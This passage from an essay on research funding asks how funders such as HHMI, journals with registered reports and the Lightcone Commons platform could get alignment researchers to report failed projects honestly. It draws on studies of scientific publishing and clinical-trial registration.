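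The employer in this model sees whether the work succeeded but not which method the agent tried. Because agents can't hide failures, the model can't show whether researchers report honestly when their failures are forgiven. The earlier model of a grantee predicts that they would report failures somewhat more, because a forgiving funder raises *a*, the chance of renewal after admitting a failure, but this prediction still needs testing.

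### The Howard Hughes study

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested the theory on American life scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, typically appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction and usually renews them at least once. If it drops them, it pays for two more years while they look for other money. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, supports a particular project for three to five years, and the NIH is much less forgiving when it decides whether to renew.

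HHMI picks scientists who are already doing very well, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would mislead. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 HHMI investigators, appointed from 1993 to 1995, with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who generally needed NIH grants to keep their laboratories going. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as career age, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and earlier high-impact papers. They dropped four investigators who were too accomplished to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment.

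That left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The researchers gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, so a lasting difference in talent would not count as an effect of the funding.

By this method, HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1 percent. Investigators also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. This fits the theory that they took more risks. But they also published more papers overall, so the share that flopped may have been about the same as for the prize winners. This comparison is rough because the 39 and 35 percent figures come from different statistical methods.

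Azoulay and colleagues count only published papers as flops. They acknowledge that researchers may abandon failed projects, and those projects would not appear in their data. Secure scientists might publish more flops because they take more risks or because they are more willing to publish disappointing results. Only the second reason would be candor, and citation counts can't distinguish the two.

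HHMI's review process suggests that a funder can forgive failures without learning much about them. Investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, but for renewal they submitted only the five most notable, with a short plan for future research. They also defended their work in person before an outside panel, which might have asked about the other papers. Past achievements did not significantly affect renewal at the first review, but they did at the second. An alignment funder that copied this process might get bolder research but see even fewer failures reported in renewal applications.

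A funder that forgives failure keeps paying for some work that will never succeed, with money that other applicants could have used. A team that has achieved little can also claim to have taken a risk. HHMI limits this problem by funding only elite scientists, which makes its approach hard to copy. The blog Nintil calls the reported effect "perhaps too good to be true," and Azoulay and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how easily the program could grow. HHMI investigators also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

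### Committing before the results are in

A registered report is a paper that a journal accepts before the researchers have their results. Reviewers judge the question and the methods, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results are, if the researchers follow their plan.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the standard papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Some registered reports repeated earlier experiments, perhaps ones that people already doubted, but leaving out direct replications raised the registered reports' figure only to 50 percent.

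Unwritten null results alone could not easily explain such a large gap. If half of psychologists' hypotheses failed, and they published at the rates found among early TESS studies (about 60 percent of strong results and 20 percent of null ones), 75 percent of published results would be positive, not 96 percent. Researchers may also have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, or rewritten the hypothesis to fit the data. They may also save registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure about, in which case the format itself explains less of the gap. Scheel and colleagues did not directly test whether registered reports reduce bias.

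Posting a plan in advance, without a journal's promise to publish, seems to do less to get failures reported. In 193 psychology studies with such plans, an average of 69 percent of results were positive, compared with 68 percent in 193 similar studies without them. These figures count many results per paper, so they aren't directly comparable with Scheel and colleagues' figures, but they suggest that the journal's promise may matter more than posting a plan.

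Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published later. Researchers had registered all the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that requires them to declare in advance which outcomes they will measure.

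Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterward, they could have reported success in about half the trials, close to the earlier 57 percent. This is the best reason to think registration changed what researchers reported.

But registration began exactly when the later period did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which makes it harder for an added treatment to show a benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. They don't claim that registration caused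 it.

Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials disagree. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favorable main results in 89 percent of unregistered trials and 64 percent of registered ones, though only 35 trials were unregistered. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to favor the new drug, possibly because researchers were quick to register the trials they expected to go well.

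### Can alignment researchers register exploratory work?

Some alignment experiments would suit a registered report, which a journal accepts before the results are known. Redwood had a target for its injury classifier, and Google DeepMind's team tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat a simpler method. A journal could have accepted either study in advance. At least one alignment funder has supported the idea, since the Long-Term Future Fund once gave the psychologist Chris Chambers $36,635 to promote registered reports in science generally.

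Much other work has no hypothesis to register. A researcher exploring the inside of a neural network may not know for months what question she is asking, and following a fixed plan might make her miss the most interesting findings. She could still register the project itself, with its starting date, a rough idea of what would count as progress, and a date by which she will post a short note on how it ended. She might describe a failure as "promising" in that note, but outsiders would at least have a list of projects that alignment groups began, and could ask about any that lacked a closing note.

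Registry entries would take researchers an hour or two per project and might give competitors ideas. A group that keeps its research secret, as MIRI did, would have to register privately with someone it trusts.

Cheating would also be easier than in medicine, because an alignment researcher can often try an idea on a small model over a weekend and register it only if it works, whereas nobody can secretly run a trial on thousands of heart patients before registering it. A funder that supplied the computing power could check the logs, much as TESS knows that every experiment it paid for took place. Vague entries would be harder to prevent, and it is hard to tell whether a project failed if its aim was never clear.

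Many medical journals made registration a condition of publication. Alignment forums have no such requirement, but a dominant funder could require registration of its grantees, which would cover much of the field at once. If one of ten equally large funders did the same, it might lose applicants to the other nine.

### Longer grants and final grants

A longer grant delays when a team could lose funding for admitting failure. MIRI and Redwood each admitted failure soon after receiving a large grant, which is consistent with this. But longer grants also make each renewal worth more. In the earlier model, where renewals lasted two years, a team with one main funder expected to lose 12.6 by being candid. Four-year renewals would double the expected loss to 25.2, though the team would face it half as often.

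The benefit would come mainly from timing. By renewal, a failure in the first year would no longer be recent, and the team might have a success to report alongside it. But the funder would lose the chance to stop a bad project early. Teams could also exploit the arrangement by being very frank about the first year and vague about the last.

HHMI's two years of extra funding resemble the exit grants that Coefficient Giving often gives to farm animal groups. But a team that is refused renewal gets this money even if it has hidden a failure. A funder could instead offer final grants only to refused teams that have fully explained what went wrong. The table applies the earlier model to a team with one main funder and assumes that a final grant is worth half as much as a renewal.

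| Who gets a final grant after a refusal | Value of admitting the failure | Value of hiding it | Gain from candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64.0 | 76.6 | −12.6 |
| Every refused team | 84.0 | 89.6 | −5.6 |
| Only teams that admitted the failure | 84.0 | 76.6 | +7.4 |

Only the last arrangement can make candor the better choice for a team motivated solely by money. The final grant must be worth at least 32 percent of a renewal, or nearly eight months of funding if renewals last two years.

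The funder would have to pay 40 of every 100 candid teams after deciding to drop them. A team that expected a refusal could collect the money by exaggerating a failure. A team with decent results that lost out to a stronger applicant would get nothing, which seems unfair and might tempt it to invent a failure. Requiring projects to register their aims at the start would make invented failures easier to spot.

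### Payment for postmortems

Paying researchers to publish postmortems would increase R, the benefit of an admission apart from renewal. In the earlier example of a public admission with one main funder, candor cost 14.6 percent of the value of a renewal. A team that hoped for a $500,000 renewal and had no other reason to publish would therefore need about $73,000 to make publishing worthwhile, so a $5,000 prize would be far too small.

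The smaller prize might still pay for a week or two of writing. That could be enough for researchers who aren't afraid but have lost interest, like nine of the 26 TESS authors who explained why they hadn't written up their results. Small prizes would also be a cheap way to learn why alignment researchers keep quiet. If $5,000 prizes brought in dozens of postmortems from grantees, fear of the funder probably wasn't the main obstacle for those teams.

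A funder offering prizes would also have to pay someone to read the entries. People could run cheap experiments that were bound to fail and write them up for money. Limiting the prizes to projects that already had a grant would prevent most of this, but would exclude researchers who paid for their own failed work.

A reply to Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, goes further, arguing that funders should switch to paying for work after it is finished, because judging completed work is easier than predicting who will do it well. Funders could, in principle, pay generously for careful work that failed. But if they mostly paid for successes, researchers would bear the whole cost of failing and have even more reason to make a weak result look good.

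### Outside evaluators and confidential reports

The World Bank and Ugandan studies give some indirect support for having someone other than the funder evaluate work, but neither shows that such a review would make an alignment team admit a failed experiment.

Such evaluation would take a lot of staff time in a field so short of grantmakers. Reviewing a quarter of 200 grants a year, at the World Bank's average of six weeks each, would take 300 weeks of work, or six or seven full-time people. Research teams would also lose time answering questions, and could steer the evaluators toward their best projects.

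Evaluators paid by the funder they are evaluating may want to please it. Young asked how the field could investigate Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and said he would welcome applications to Lightcone Commons from investigative journalists (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, November 2026). It is admirable for a funder to pay for investigations of itself, but readers would reasonably wonder whether the journalists hoped for a second grant. Sempere had no such hope when he reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, but he still kept most of his judgments private out of consideration for the grantees.

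Young would also like AI safety to have a "reporting function," though he doesn't know how to prevent it from having a chilling effect. Austin Chen replied with a proposal for an "AI safety court" that would settle allegations and publish its reasoning. Both proposals are for handling complaints about people, so they don't cover experiments that didn't work.

A confidential archive would suit failed research better. Teams could tell a trusted third party what went wrong, and the archive could publish anonymous summaries a year later. The field is so small that many readers would still guess which team had tried a particular method. A longer delay would help hide the team's identity but make the summary less useful, because AI models change quickly. Somebody would also have to pay for staff whom both researchers and funders trusted. A team could deposit one harmless failure just to claim that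 it reports failures. There is no evidence that such an archive would work for alignment research, but a small trial would be fairly cheap.

### Lightcone Commons and shared evaluation

Having more funders helps a candid team only if one of them might support it after another has refused. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka's organization launched in 2026, makes it easier for new donors to join. Its evaluators rank projects by where the next dollar would do the most good, and donors choose which evaluators to follow or rank the projects themselves. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, expected about $20 million in grants in the first round and hoped for more every three months.

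The platform lets donors and evaluators disagree. Nobody has a veto, so a team with a failed project needs only one evaluator who thinks it was a good attempt, as long as donors give enough money on that evaluator's recommendation. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the same team would need a high average score.

But the platform also encourages evaluators to debate one another's assessments, and donors can read almost all of them. Debate may correct or spread an unfair judgment of a failed project. If two donors each had a 37 percent chance of funding a team that had been refused money, and judged separately, the team's chance of getting funded would be about 60 percent. If both followed the same evaluator, it would stay at 37 percent. Lightcone Commons could protect some independence by having evaluators record their rankings before they read anyone else's. This would take evaluators little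 effort, though they could get around it by talking privately first.

Much of the money also comes from familiar donors, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were expected to be among the biggest funders in the first round. In an earlier round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a related program, Lightspeed Grants, used different groups of recommenders, but Tallinn was the largest funder of both. A candid team could still benefit if Tallinn really let the two groups reach different conclusions.

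Donors pay a 5 percent fee, of which 2 percentage points go to the evaluators they follow. On $20 million, the evaluators would share up to $400,000. An evaluator who wants to keep her followers has some reason to hope that the teams she recommended don't announce their failures. The platform could reduce this incentive by judging evaluators partly on how well they predicted problems. Young has also heard that earlier programs, in which donors gave individuals money to distribute, led groups of friends to "perform" for those individuals. Having more people distribute money could increase the number of people to impress.

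An admission of failure in a Lightcone Commons application could also reach many people. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, donors and evaluators can see each application by default and may share it with outsiders for advice. Writing about a failure there is therefore more like publishing a postmortem than telling one grantmaker on the phone. Applicants can leave highly sensitive details out of the form and ask evaluators to contact them directly, but a team might not want to draw attention to a failure that way.

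The required sections of the application cover the work, the use of the money, the people involved and practical details, but not what went wrong with the applicant's last project. A question about that would take applicants a few minutes to answer. Some would choose failures that make them look good, but evaluators could request a full list of the projects the team had started and ask about any the applicant hadn't mentioned.
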